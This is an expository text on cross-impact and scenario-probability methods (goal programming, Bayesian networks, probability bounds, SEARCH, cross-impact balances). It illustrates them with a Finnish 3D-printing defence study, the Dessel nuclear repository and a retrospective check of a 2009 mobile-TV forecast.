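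De Kluyver and Moskowitz took a third route in *Assessing Scenario Probabilities Via Interactive Goal Programming* (1984). Goal programming treats each judgement as a target, with one variable for the amount by which the solution falls short of it and another for the amount by which it overshoots:

(sum of the scenarios concerned) + shortfall − overshoot = target

The objective is to minimise the total of the shortfalls and overshoots, with weights if some judgements deserve more trust than others. All variables must be at least 0, and the scenario probabilities must add up to 1. The method needs probabilities for the single events, but a ranking or an interval is enough for the conditional ones. For example, an interval of 0.6 to 0.8 becomes two inequalities, which require the probabilities of the scenarios with both events to add up to at least 0.6 and at most 0.8 times the probability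 of the condition. Brauers and Weber later also used linear programming for scenario probabilities.

These choices matter in the three-event example, where every value of x fits perfectly.

| How the method chooses | Probability that all three events happen |
|---|---|
| Accept any distribution that meets the constraints (Dalkey) | 0 to 0.25 |
| Give the likeliest scenario the highest probability (SMIC 74) | 0 or 0.25 |
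| Minimise deviations with the simplex algorithm (goal programming) | 0 or 0.25 |
| Stay as close as possible to equal probabilities | 0.125 |

Godet's rule produces a tie between the two ends of the range. A different set of four scenarios has a probability of 0.25 each at either end, so the case in which all three events happen is among the likeliest at one end and impossible at the other. The simplex algorithm, the standard way to solve linear programmes, stops at a corner of the set of solutions, so it also gives one end or the other unless the analyst adds a further goal. Choosing either end over 0.125 adds no information from the experts.

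### Fitting the multipliers

Roponen and Salo keep the squared differences of SMIC but hold the probabilities of the individual states fixed. For each pair of states that the experts have judged, they multiply the two marginal probabilities and the multiplier C to get a target for the joint probability. They then choose the scenario probabilities q that minimise the sum of

[q(a and b) − C × P(a) × P(b)]²

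The scenarios with a given state must add up exactly to the experts' probability for that state, and none may be negative.

The bus maker's two factors are small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the planners use the Finnish scale and give these multipliers.

| Pair | Multiplier | Target | Fitted probability | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap batteries, ban | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.4125 | 1.38 |
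| Cheap batteries, no ban | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.1875 | 0.63 |
| Dear batteries, ban | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0875 | 0.44 |
| Dear batteries, no ban | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.3125 | 1.56 |

The targets add up to 1.05. Let y be the probability of cheap batteries with a ban. Because the marginals are fixed at 0.60 and 0.50, the other three probabilities must be 0.60 − y, 0.50 − y and y − 0.10. The sum of squares becomes (y − 0.45)² + 3 × (y − 0.40)², which is smallest at y = 0.4125. All four judgements have moved a little, but the first moved most, as the last column shows, so the analysts should go back to the planners about that one. Roponen and Salo recommend using the implied multipliers in this way.

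With 177,147 scenarios, the same calculation is too large. Workstations with 16 to 32 gigabytes of RAM ran out of memory once there were tens of thousands of scenarios, so Roponen and Salo add the factors one at a time.

1. Take the first factor with the probabilities that the experts gave its states.
2. Add a second factor. Choose its probabilities, given each state of the first, so that they come as close as possible to the multipliers while its own marginal probabilities stay exact.
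3. Multiply to get the probability of each combination of the two.
4. Add a third factor, conditional on those combinations, and continue in this way until all the factors are in.

Later judgements cannot change the results of earlier steps, so the factors that enter first influence the outcome most. The sequence should therefore begin with factors that the later ones don't affect.

The order made little difference when Roponen and Salo tested five orders on each of ten random distributions of eight three-state factors. Between any two orders, the differences in all 6,561 scenario probabilities added up to less than 0.03, and the difference from a direct calculation was about as small. But this agreement is not evidence that either method finds the true distribution, because many distributions can fit the same pairs. Roponen and Salo acknowledge that several solutions may be optimal and that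 the answer depends on the solver and its starting point. Their starting point gives results close to equal probabilities, which they consider appropriate where the experts have stated no dependence.

An analyst can also measure how much this default matters. With the implied multipliers as exact constraints, a second optimisation finds the highest and lowest probabilities a chosen scenario can have without worsening the fit to the judgements. In the three-event example, these would be 0.25 and 0.

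### Bayesian networks

Experts can narrow the range without judging any triples if they say which influences are only indirect. Suppose the bus maker's grid operator builds depot connections because of the ban and pays no attention to battery prices. Once the planners know whether there is a ban, also knowing battery prices doesn't change their estimate of how likely the connections are. Battery prices and depot connections are *conditionally independent* given the ban.

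A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of such relations. Each factor is a node, arrows join the factors that depend on each other directly, and each node has a table of probabilities for its states given the states of the nodes that point to it. Here the arrows run from batteries to ban and from ban to grid. Let the probability of a timely grid connection be 0.75 with a ban and 0.40 without. The probability of cheap batteries, a ban and a timely connection is then a product of table entries:

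0.60 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.315

The same assumption would settle the three-event example. If A affects C only through B, then x = 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the range disappears. The answer then depends on a claim about the world that an expert can dispute, rather than on which solution a solver happens to return.

The network can also be used to reason against the direction of its arrows. A timely grid connection has an overall probability of 0.575. If the planners learn that the connection will be timely, the probability of a ban rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and that of cheap batteries from 0.60 to 0.67. Like the rival's launch, the connection is evidence about battery prices but does not affect them, so planners have to check that a network's arrows describe causes before using it to test an action.

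### 3D printing for the Finnish Defence Forces

Roponen and Salo tried their method on a question from the Finnish military about how 3D printing will affect the Defence Forces by 2035, especially the supply of spare parts. A literature review and interviews produced ten factors. A panel from the military and research community, with expertise in military logistics and in the business and technology of 3D printing, then discussed them in a four-hour video workshop. The panel split progress in manufacturing into printing speed and printing cost, bringing the total to eleven factors, each with three states.

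Of the eleven factors, three describe the industry worldwide, four describe Finland (industry growth, trained graduates, regulation and standards) and four describe the Defence Forces (their use of printed objects, their access to model files, and the printing of spare parts in peacetime and in a crisis). The panel gave each state of each factor a probability. For example, it put the probability that printed spare parts would have low importance at 70 per cent in peacetime and 45 per cent in a crisis. It judged cross-impacts only for pairs of factors that seemed informative about each other, and the method treated the rest as conditionally independent. A laptop computed all 177,147 scenario probabilities in 3.9 seconds.

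Among the 2,187 combinations of the seven factors outside the Defence Forces, the most likely had a probability of 8.62 per cent. It had the middle state for every factor, including steady growth and printing that was two to ten times faster and 50 to 90 per cent cheaper. A pessimistic combination, with the lowest state for six factors and regulation much like that of other manufacturing, had a probability of 2.28 per cent. Multiplying the panel's marginal probabilities gives the probabilities these combinations would have if the factors were independent.

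| Combination of the seven outside factors | If independent | With cross-impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Middle state for all seven | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Lowest state for six, ordinary regulation | 0.11% | 2.3% |

The cross-impacts make the first combination seven times as likely and the second twenty times as likely. Effects this large are a good reason to collect cross-impacts and an equally good reason to worry about their quality, because the panel gave its judgements on a coarse scale and some of them contradicted each other.

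In the most likely combination, printed spare parts are very likely to be at least significant in a crisis but unlikely to be so in peacetime. Since the forces build up their crisis capabilities in peacetime, Roponen and Salo advise special attention to training and procedures, which seem unlikely to develop by themselves. In the pessimistic combination, printing hardly matters for spare parts. Across all scenarios, there is a 41 per cent probability that it plays no great role in either peacetime or a crisis. This figure is less informative than it seems, because the panel had already put the probability of low importance in a crisis at 45 per cent, which was therefore the upper limit. The calculation did show that low importance in a crisis nearly always comes with low importance in peacetime. If the two were independent, the figure would have been about 32 per cent.

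Probably the most useful finding is that significant use of printed spare parts had practically no probability if the forces printed only individual items or had almost no access to model files. A library of such files takes a long time to build, so the forces should start early if they think printing is worthwhile. Common sense might have led to the same advice, but the calculation supports it in every scenario, not just the few that a committee writes up. We won't know whether the probabilities are any good before 2035, and even then one outcome will be weak evidence of the quality of a distribution over 177,147 scenarios.

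The method has been tried at least once more, in *Technology forecasting with a probabilistic cross-impact method* (Laurila, 2023), a bachelor's thesis that Salo supervised, on drones in Finland in 2040. In the most likely scenarios, anyone can own a mass-produced civilian drone, and the law is much as it is today. Military drones are hard to detect but cheap to destroy, and fly almost autonomously under human guidance. In the Bayesian network, the military factors influenced the civilian ones more than the other way round.

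### Bounds instead of a single answer

Salo and colleagues keep every distribution that the judgements allow and report the highest and lowest risk among them.

They also try to prevent contradictions instead of repairing them. Before each new question, a computer calculates the smallest and largest values the answer could take given all the judgements so far. After P(A) = 0.8 and P(B) = 0.5, it would show the expert that P(A given B) must lie between 0.6 and 1. Experts may answer with an interval, which suits people who doubt they can give a precise number. If an answer still conflicts with earlier ones, the expert widens or withdraws it. The drawback is that earlier answers limit later ones, even if the earlier ones were wrong. The computation is also harder than for Roponen and Salo's fit, because a bound on a multiplier involves the product of two uncertain marginals.

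Let u(s) be the expected harm in scenario s, or the probability of an unacceptable outcome there. The risk is the sum of u(s) × p(s) over all scenarios. A computer finds the largest and smallest values of this sum that are consistent with all the judgements. The system counts as safe if the maximum is below the tolerable level, and as unsafe if the minimum is above it. Otherwise, the analysts have to gather more information. For example, if an accident requires all three events of the earlier example, the risk is between 0 and 0.25. The analysts can then approve the system if the tolerable level is 0.30, but not if it is 0.20.

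This caution suits safety work, where underestimates can lead to deaths and overestimates usually cost money. Leaving scenarios out makes the sum too low, which is also why Salo and colleagues criticise cross-impact methods that keep only a few consistent scenarios.

Their example is a planned nuclear waste repository at Dessel, Belgium. Nine factors, such as earthquakes, water flow, cracks and how fast barriers decay, have two or three states each, giving 1,152 scenarios. Each scenario has a probability that the radiation dose to people exceeds a safety threshold. The inputs came largely from an existing Bayesian network of the site and included, for example, a probability of a major earthquake between 0.0050 and 0.0088. Salo and colleagues then computed the upper bound on the total probability of exceeding the threshold, adding information in three steps.

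| Information used | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the single states | 0.576 |
| Also cross-impacts between factors that the network links | 0.571 |
| Also near-independence of six factors | 0.427 |

The figures are illustrative, and Salo and colleagues stress that they do not indicate whether the repository is safe. The second step includes some strong effects, such as a major earthquake making fast decay of the barriers between 1.6 and 7 times as likely. Yet it hardly lowers the bound, because the maximisation can still combine bad states of factors that nobody has linked. The third step prevents this by keeping every multiplier between the states of six factors, including earthquakes, water flow and cracks, within 0.995 to 1.005. These statements of near-independence lower the bound by 0.144, nearly thirty times as much as the second step's statements about influences.

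Workshops rarely spend time on pairs that don't affect each other, and leave those cells of the matrix blank. In the 3D-printing study, a blank meant conditional independence. In the method of Salo and colleagues, it means the dependence is unknown, so any dependence consistent with the other judgements is possible. At Dessel, the choice between these meanings accounts for most of the difference between an upper bound of 0.571 and one of 0.427.

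## Repeated cross-impact handling and the mobile television study

Thirteen factors form 78 pairs. Even with only two states per factor, each pair has four combinations to judge, which makes 312 ratings, and few managers will complete that many. SEARCH (Scenario Evaluation and Analysis through Repeated Cross-impact Handling) shortens the questionnaire by sorting the factors into themes, such as technology and demand. Experts rate pairs only within a theme, and a computer calculates the most probable combinations for each theme, called *subscenarios*. Experts then rate the leading subscenarios of different themes against one another, and the computer repeats the calculation to produce complete scenarios.

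A 2009 study of television on mobile phones handled thirteen factors with 114 ratings in this way. Its tables include enough data for readers to check the arithmetic, and the market it described has since ended.

### Ratings in place of conditional probabilities

The calculation inside SEARCH comes from Brauers and Weber's *A new method of scenario analysis for strategic planning* (1988), which followed their 1986 German article. They first determine which scenarios are compatible, meaning that their states can go together, then calculate probabilities, and finally choose a few main scenarios.

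The experts give a marginal probability for every state, as in other cross-impact methods. They also give each pair of states a *compatibility rating*, a small whole number for how well the two fit together, instead of estimating conditional probabilities or multipliers. Linear programming, which De Kluyver and Moskowitz had used for the same purpose four years earlier, then turns the marginals and ratings into scenario probabilities.

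A related method uses ratings to shorten a list of scenarios. Pishvaee, Fathi and Jolai (2008), in *A fuzzy clustering-based method for scenario analysis in strategic planning*, studied a pharmaceutical company with seven factors and 96 possible scenarios. Experts rated the compatibility of each pair of states from 1 (very low) through 3 (medium) to 5 (very high). The method removed any scenario that contained a pair rated "very low" or had an average rating below medium. A clustering program then grouped the remaining scenarios into a few main ones.

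Ratings are easy to collect, but they have no fixed meaning. A multiplier of 2 has a definite meaning in terms of probability, but the analyst or the programmer, rather than the expert, has to decide how much probability a rating of 4 represents.

### Videotel and the four phases

Sapio (1995) built SEARCH by putting this cross-impact calculation inside a qualitative procedure. He complained that most published scenarios had little to do with real strategic planning, because they were either too vague to guide a decision or too specific and quantitative for the real world. He tried SEARCH on Videotel, the Italian public videotex service, which sent pages of text and simple graphics to terminals over the telephone network. The probabilities came from experts at SIP, the public network carrier, who had a stake in the service.

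The procedure has four phases.

1. *Detect the key factors.* The analysts list the variables and sort them into constant, predictable and uncertain ones. Predictable variables get an ordinary forecast. The uncertain ones divide into independent factors, which get states, and dependent factors, which the analysts work out later from the rest. The independent factors then go into themes.
2. *Collect the judgements.* Experts estimate the marginal probability of every state and rate the compatibility of states within each theme.
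3. *Calculate.* The program finds the probability of every subscenario. The analysts keep the most significant ones, obtain ratings for pairs of subscenarios from different themes and run the program again. They then group similar scenarios.
4. *Interpret.* The analysts work out the dependent factors and add the constant and predictable ones, so that each bare combination becomes a full description of a future. Then they draw conclusions for strategy.

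### Thirteen factors, forty managers

Pagani (2009), in *Roadmapping 3G mobile TV*, applied SEARCH to the European and American markets for 2008 to 2011. At the time, two technologies could bring television to a phone. A third-generation (3G) mobile network could send a separate stream to each viewer, which used more capacity as the audience grew. A broadcast network could send one signal to everybody, but it needed its own transmitters and frequencies, and phones with a special receiver. In 2008 the European Union endorsed DVB-H, the European standard for such broadcasts.

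Fifteen workshops with 190 participants produced hypotheses about what leads people to adopt 3G services. Sixty delegates at two more workshops and 20 academics at a conference discussed these hypotheses, and Pagani interviewed 11 managers face to face.

Pagani then sorted the variables into constant, predictable and uncertain ones. The constant variables included the end of analogue television in 2012. The predictable ones included the cost and price of handsets, and innovation in services and applications. The cross-impact calculation used thirteen uncertain factors, grouped into four themes, and left out four uncertain trends, including the number of handsets in use. The numbers are the managers' probabilities for the states named.

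| Theme | Factors |
|---|---|
| Technology | Many broadcast channels 0.55; 3G and broadcast networks integrated 0.65; IP Datacast (sending programmes and files over the broadcast network as internet data) adopted 0.68 |
| Business model | Many programmes made for mobile 0.59; high advertising revenue 0.47; widespread value-added services 0.58; much sharing of networks and revenue 0.56 |
| Demand | Users see high benefits 0.51; high willingness to pay 0.46; use mainly outdoors 0.58 |
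| Competition | Strong price competition 0.60; frequencies reorganised 0.51; new players enter 0.53 |

All thirteen probabilities lie between 0.46 and 0.68. These are fairly close to 0.5, so any information about which scenario is likely had to come mostly from the ratings.

The numbers come from forty managers responsible for launching and developing mobile television. Fourteen worked for network operators, eight for content aggregators, seven for handset makers, six for application providers, four for solution providers and one for a content provider.

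### The technology theme, step by step

Three factors with two states each give eight subscenarios. The last column below lists the probability each subscenario would have if the factors were independent.

| Channels | Networks integrated | IP Datacast | Published probability | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Yes | Yes | 0.2375 | 0.2431 |
| Few | Yes | Yes | 0.2045 | 0.1989 |
| Many | No | Yes | 0.1365 | 0.1309 |
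| Many | Yes | No | 0.1200 | 0.1144 |
| Few | No | Yes | 0.1015 | 0.1071 |
| Few | Yes | No | 0.0880 | 0.0936 |
| Many | No | No | 0.0560 | 0.0616 |
| Few | No | No | 0.0560 | 0.0504 |

(Pagani's table has "low" for the channels in the fourth row. That must be a misprint, since the same combination would otherwise appear twice.)

The published probabilities add up to 1 and are consistent with the marginals. The four rows with many channels add up to 0.55 (0.2375 + 0.1365 + 0.1200 + 0.0560), the rows with integrated networks to 0.65, and the rows with IP Datacast to 0.68.

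The two columns of probabilities differ by only 0.0056 in every row, in one direction or the other, because each pair of factors in the published figures is independent. For example, integrated networks and IP Datacast occur together with probability 0.2375 + 0.2045 = 0.442, which is exactly 0.65 × 0.68. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the ratings did not link any two factors in this theme.

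Judgements about pairs do not determine the probability that all three states occur together. Given these pairs, it could be anything from 0.1815 to 0.2935, and the published 0.2375 is the midpoint. The probability of the leading technology subscenario therefore comes from three marginals and a rule for choosing among equally good solutions. The competition theme also has three independent pairs and a top probability at the midpoint of its range. The demand theme's top probability is at the midpoint too, but one of its pairs is not independent.

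The ratings may have had so little effect because some of them were inconsistent. Pagani's matrices use 1 for states that exclude each other, such as many and few channels, and 3 seems to be neutral. Many channels are rated 3 with integrated networks but 2 with separate networks. These ratings can't both be right, because the networks must be either integrated or separate. The program apparently followed the neutral ratings. The questionnaire's wording can't have helped either, because respondents were asked how strongly one factor affected another, which has a direction, while a compatibility rating has none.

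This matters most for the demand theme. High willingness to pay together with low perceived benefits is rated 1, the same as two states that can't coexist. Pishvaee and colleagues' rule would have removed both subscenarios with that pair. Here they have a combined probability of 0.21, compared with 0.225 if the two factors were independent. By the published figures, the probability of high willingness to pay is 0.49 if users see large benefits in mobile television and 0.43 if they see small ones. It seems unlikely that forty managers in the industry thought perceived benefits made so little difference.

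The ratings did have a clear effect in the business-model theme. High advertising revenue has a probability of 0.59 if there are many programmes made for mobile and 0.32 if there are few. But in this theme the probabilities of the sixteen subscenarios do not add up to the marginals the managers estimated. They imply 0.55 instead of 0.59 for many programmes made for mobile, and 0.52 instead of 0.58 for widespread value-added services. Perhaps the computer program could not match both the marginals and the ratings, and departed from the marginals.

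### What pooling did to the forty

Pagani also calculated the subscenarios separately for five groups of companies. Content providers were the most sceptical, with 46 per cent for low benefits, low willingness to pay and outdoor use, but they made up 2.5 per cent of the sample, which is one person.

The other groups disagreed too. For the fifteen content aggregators and handset makers, the most probable outcome was the opposite one, with high benefits and high willingness to pay. The pooled table nevertheless ranks the pessimistic subscenario first, with a probability of 0.1715, which is lower than the figure for any single group (the lowest is 0.1732). An average of the groups' results could not be lower than all of them, so the program presumably ran on averaged answers. When one manager thinks that two states go well together and another thinks the reverse, the average is a neutral rating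 that reflects neither opinion.

### From subscenarios to one scenario

Thirteen two-state factors have 8,192 possible combinations. Pagani reduced these to 81 by keeping only the three most probable subscenarios in each of the four themes (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), then rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 within each theme. The probability of the leading technology subscenario, for example, rose from 0.2375 to 0.41.

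A second matrix then rated each of the twelve subscenarios against those of the other themes. This takes 54 more ratings, which are much harder to give than the 60 within themes. For instance, the rater has to decide how well "few special programmes, low advertising revenue, widespread value-added services and much sharing" goes with "high benefits, low willingness to pay and outdoor use". Pagani does not report who gave these ratings.

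The program ran again, and the most probable of the 81 scenarios came out at 0.040. It combines the leading subscenario of each theme:

- *Technology:* there are many DVB-H channels, operators integrate the broadcast and 3G networks, and they adopt IP Datacast.
- *Business model:* many programmes are made for mobile, advertising revenue is high, value-added services are widespread, and companies share networks and revenue.
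- *Demand:* users see little benefit, are unwilling to pay much and watch mainly outdoors.
- *Competition:* price competition is strong, governments reorganise the frequencies, and new players enter.

This scenario is odd because the industry does nearly everything right and the public is not interested. It could still be plausible if advertisers funded a free service, which Pagani reports the managers expected alongside programmes sold on demand. But advertisers pay for audiences, and people who see little benefit in a service do not watch it for long.

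The top scenario has a probability of 0.040. If all 81 scenarios were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.012. If the themes were independent, the top scenario would have 0.41 × 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.35, or about 0.020, so the ratings between themes doubled its probability. Three of those ratings account for the increase. The pessimistic demand subscenario and the one with strong competition and new entrants have a rating of 5 with each other, the only 5 in the matrix, and the prosperous business model has a rating of 4 with each of them. The scenario's other three pairs have neutral ratings of 3.

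The second most likely scenario has a probability of 0.027, and the ten scenarios Pagani lists account for about a quarter of the total probability. Users see high benefits in seven of those ten. The managers had also rated high benefits slightly more likely than low, at 0.51. But in the strategic analysis Pagani considers only the top scenario, where users see low benefits.

The cut to 81 scenarios matters more than any of this. The retained subscenarios account for 58 per cent of the probability in technology, 27 in business models, 47 in demand and 46 in competition. If the themes were independent, the 81 scenarios would cover 0.58 × 0.27 × 0.47 × 0.46, or about 3 per cent, of all futures. The top scenario's 0.040 is a share of that 3 per cent, so its probability among all futures would be about 1 in 740. Even if the themes are strongly dependent, the 81 scenarios can't cover more than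 27 per cent of all futures, because each includes one of the three retained business models. The top scenario therefore can't be more likely than about 1 in 90.

Keeping only the leading subscenarios removes some states entirely. All three leading technology subscenarios include IP Datacast, although the managers put the chance that the industry would not use it at 32 per cent. Little sharing of networks and revenue (probability 0.44), mainly indoor use (0.42) and limited price competition (0.40) are also lost. If these four factors were independent, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the missing states occurs.

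In *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) guard against this kind of loss with a program that assesses every combination of states and then picks the smallest set of consistent scenarios in which each state appears at least once. They also object to methods, including Brauers and Weber's, that limit the number of factors to keep the calculation small. A present-day laptop could easily handle the 8,192 combinations in the mobile television study, so the themes are no longer needed to reduce computation, though they still save the experts time.

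### A roadmap without dates

Pagani calls the final table of ten scenarios a "roadmap of mobile TV", but it has no time axis, layers or milestones. It does not show whether handsets have to come before programmes, or how early a government must free the frequencies for operators to use them by 2011. SEARCH deals with time in its first phase, when analysts forecast the predictable variables over the whole period, but the article includes no such forecasts.

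The study's top scenario needs reorganised frequencies by 2011, the end of its horizon. Ending analogue television frees frequencies, but Pagani's date for that was 2012. That date was about right, and Digital TV News' *22 of 27 EU countries implement analogue TV switch-off by end-2012* confirms it for most of the EU. A planner who had put both dates on one time axis would have had to ask where the scenario's frequencies would come from.

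### What became of broadcast mobile television

In the United States, DVB-H had failed before the article came out. Crown Castle's service, Modeo, started in New York in 2006 and closed in 2007. In February 2008 the telecoms regulator approved AT&T's purchase of Aloha Partners, one of the companies behind a planned rival called Hiwire. The chip designer Qualcomm lasted longer with its own broadcasting standard, MediaFLO. Its service, FLO TV, reached Verizon's phones in 2007 and AT&T's in 2008. It was losing money by July 2010 and closed in March 2011. Qualcomm sold the frequencies to AT&T for $1.93 billion, more than it had paid for them.

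Europe's services lasted a little longer. Fierce Network's *European mobile TV still breathing but only just* reports that Austria had 10,000 subscribers by the end of October 2008. The Austrian service ended in 2010. According to *Swisscom kills DVB-H service* (2010), the Swiss operator dropped DVB-H in April 2010 because too few devices could receive it. It offered television over 3G instead. Spain ended its service soon afterwards, and TV Technology's *Spain ends terrestrial mobile TV service* quotes an official who found no "appropriate business model".

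Operators in Italy had invested the most in mobile television. TIM and Vodafone were paying €14 million a year to use the network of the broadcaster Mediaset, and 3 Italia had spent €220 million on a television channel to get its frequencies. *End of road for mobile TV in Italy?* (Pekic, 2010) reports that 3 Italia had aimed for seven million active users by 2011, but by 2010 was giving the service away. TIM was about to close its service, and no Italian service lasted beyond 2012.

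In the Netherlands, KPN launched a DVB-H mobile television service in 2008 with three phones that could receive the signal. It had 40,000 customers within a year, but the number fell to 20,000 as no new phones appeared, and KPN closed the service on 1 June 2011, according to Telecompaper's *KPN abandons DVB-H mobile TV service*. Finland's service closed in March 2012 for lack of subscribers.

People in the industry mostly blamed the handsets. The Broadcast Mobile Convergence Forum, an industry group, considered the lack of attractive handsets the main cause of the failures. Phil Laven, who had chaired the organisation behind DVB-H, wrote in 2016 that the technology had worked, but that network operators were reluctant to include it in the phones they subsidised. There is also evidence for a simpler explanation, that people had little interest in watching. Even while KPN's service was free,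 people with a suitable phone watched for only about nine minutes a day. The two causes also reinforce each other, since makers don't build receivers into phones for a service that few people use.

A third cause was the iPhone, which the industry had not planned for. TV Technology's *Mobile TV takes three steps forward in Asia, North America* describes Swisscom's change of course as probably inevitable once the Swiss had bought more than 600,000 iPhones. The iPhone had no DVB-H receiver, but it could show video over an ordinary data connection. Swisscom's replacement service offered 34 live channels on phones and computers for 9 francs a month.

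### Factor by factor

The table sets the top scenario against what happened by the end of 2011.

| Factor | Top scenario | Managers' probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channels | Many | 0.55 | Ten at KPN's launch; no agreed meaning of "many" |
| 3G and broadcast networks | Integrated | 0.65 | No: Swisscom moved from broadcast to 3G |
| IP Datacast | Adopted | 0.68 | Lost its purpose when the DVB-H services closed |
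| Programmes made for mobile | Many | 0.59 | Few: KPN had one such channel, and Pekic cites a lack of original content in Italy |
| Advertising revenue | High | 0.47 | Almost certainly low |
| Value-added services | Widespread | 0.58 | Unlikely, with audiences this small |
| Sharing of networks and revenue | Much | 0.56 | Some, as between Mediaset and two Italian operators |
| Benefits seen by users | Low | 0.49 | Low |
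| Willingness to pay | Low | 0.54 | Low |
| Place of use | Outdoors | 0.58 | Unknown |
| Price competition | Strong | 0.60 | Unclear: 3 Italia charged nothing, but hardly because of its rivals |
| Frequencies | Reorganised | 0.51 | Late and uneven |
| New players | Enter | 0.53 | Entered, then left |

The scenario was right about demand, which Pagani called the most critical and uncertain theme. It deserves credit for this because the study's respondents were in charge of launching the product. It was wrong about the business model and the integration of the networks. About half of the factors allow no clear verdict, often because their states have no threshold. For example, "high" advertising revenue could mean anything from a million euros to a billion.

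The managers' probability estimates were a poorer guide to the outcome than the scenario. In the published demand table, low benefits combined with low willingness to pay had a probability of 0.28. The combination of few special programmes, low advertising revenue and few value-added services had a probability of 0.15. If demand and business models were independent, the probability that both would fail, as they did, was about 0.04.

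Demand and the business model are not independent, because if nobody watches, the programmes, the advertising and the extra services all suffer. Yet the matrix between themes shows the opposite pattern, with a 4 for pessimistic demand and the prosperous business model and only a 2 for pessimistic demand and the poor one. None of the ten scenarios in the final table combines pessimistic demand with the poor business model. Comparing the two cells in 2008 would have revealed the problem.

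Two other errors date from the first phase, before anyone had estimated a probability. The study listed the number of handsets as an uncertain trend but did not include it in the thirteen factors. The fourth phase of SEARCH would have covered it as a dependent factor, but the article contains no estimate for it. The study also classed innovation in services and applications, which turned out to include the smartphone, as predictable. A better matrix or linear programme could not have corrected either error, because both variables lay outside the calculation. However, these are faults of this application, and another team using SEARCH could have sorted the variables differently.

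### How much one market can prove

The failure of the top scenario does not refute the study, because a scenario with a probability of 0.040 should fail 96 times in 100, even if one of the 81 scenarios is certain to occur. Judging the probabilities would require a scoring rule that compares many forecasts with their outcomes, but the study covers only one market. The thirteen factors don't count as thirteen separate tests, because most of the failures in the table result from the same lack of viewers.

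The case also does not show that the industry would have done better with another method, or that any company acted on this one. The Italian operators had signed their contracts years before the article appeared. An operator that read it in 2009 could have taken a useful warning from the demand theme alone, without the arithmetic that followed.

Comparison with other forecasts of the same market would be more informative, but few people have tried it. *A comparative analysis of published scenarios for m-business* (Camponovo, Debetaz and Pigneur, 2004) reviewed six scenario studies of mobile business and found that most ignored the others and never compared results. In one of the six, *Wireless Foresight 2015* from 2003, wireless services grow explosively while open, internet-based networks end the mobile operators' dominance. That is much closer to the world of the smartphone than anything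 in the 2009 table. But the study had three other scenarios, including one in which a recession and evidence that mobile phones emit harmful radiation hold the industry back. Four such different scenarios were more likely to include something like the truth than one chosen from 81 similar ones, but none had a probability, so an operator in 2003 could not tell from them which to expect.

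## Internal consistency without probabilities

The program used in the mobile television study turned managers' ratings into probabilities, and much of the precision in the results came from the program. *Cross-impact balances* (CIB), a method dating from 2006, leaves the ratings as they are and finds scenarios whose parts support one another, without estimating how likely any scenario is. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) is a book-length account of the method.

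A typical CIB study has 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each. Experts score how each state of a factor influences each state of every other factor, from −3 (strongly restricting) to +3 (strongly promoting). A free program, ScenarioWizard, then checks all combinations of states and lists the *consistent* ones, in which every factor is in the state that the others support most.

### Scores and impact sums

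The scale looks like the one in the Finnish 3D-printing study, but there Roponen and Salo converted each score into a probability multiplier, whereas in CIB the program adds the scores together as weights. CIB scores also have a direction, so the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A are judged separately and may have opposite signs. A multiplier between two states is the same in both directions because it describes how often they occur together.

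The bus maker's planners might look at three factors: the battery price (falling or flat), the charging network (dense or sparse) and a government subsidy for electric vehicles (on or off). They judge that falling prices encourage companies to build chargers, and that a dense network leads to more vehicle sales, which bring battery prices down. A falling price therefore scores +2 for "dense network" and a flat price −2, while a dense network scores +2 for "falling price" and a sparse network −2. The subsidy helps both a little, so it scores +1 for each when it is on and −1 when it is off. But the government tends to end the subsidy once batteries get cheaper, so a falling price scores −1 for "subsidy on" and a flat price +1. The network does not affect the subsidy. Each score changes sign for the opposite state, so a falling price scores −2 for "sparse network".

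| Influence of ↓ on → | Falling | Flat | Dense | Sparse | On | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falling | | | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Price flat | | | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Network dense | +2 | −2 | | | 0 | 0 |
| Network sparse | −2 | +2 | | | 0 | 0 |
| Subsidy on | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Subsidy off | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |

To check a scenario, the planners take the rows of its three states and add them up column by column. For falling prices, a dense network and a subsidy, the "falling" column gives 2 + 1 = 3 and the "flat" column gives −3. Each total is an *impact sum*. In general, let z be a scenario, z(i) the state of factor i in it, and C the score in the matrix. The impact sum of state l of factor j is

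S(j, l) = sum of C(z(i) → l) over all factors i other than j

The scenario is consistent if, for every factor j and every state l of that factor,

S(j, z(j)) ≥ S(j, l)

A tie therefore counts as consistent. In the example, each factor has two states whose scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a state has the most support, or ties for it, when its impact sum is zero or positive. The table lists the sums for the states in each scenario. Its last column gives the scenario that results if every factor moves to its best-supported state.

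| Price, network, subsidy | Price | Network | Subsidy | Next scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, dense, off | +1 | +1 | +1 | The same |
| Flat, sparse, on | +1 | +1 | +1 | The same |
| Falling, dense, on | +3 | +3 | −1 | Falling, dense, off |
| Flat, sparse, off | +3 | +3 | −1 | Flat, sparse, on |
| Falling, sparse, on | −1 | −3 | −1 | Flat, dense, off |
| Flat, dense, off | −1 | −3 | −1 | Falling, sparse, on |
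| Falling, sparse, off | −3 | −1 | +1 | Flat, dense, off |
| Flat, dense, on | −3 | −1 | +1 | Falling, sparse, on |

Two of the eight scenarios are consistent. In one, cheap batteries and plentiful chargers sustain each other and the government has withdrawn its subsidy. In the other, batteries and chargers have both stalled and the government is still paying. The scenario a committee might well write first, with falling prices, a dense network and a subsidy, is inconsistent because the first two lead the government to withdraw the third. Its three sums add up to 5, against 3 for each consistent scenario, but the rule does not pick the scenario with the most total support, and a single badly supported state is enough to exclude one.

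### Succession, fixed points and cycles

An inconsistent scenario can serve as a starting point. *Succession* moves each factor to the state with the largest impact sum and then repeats the calculation for the new scenario:

z′(j) = the state l for which S(j, l) is largest

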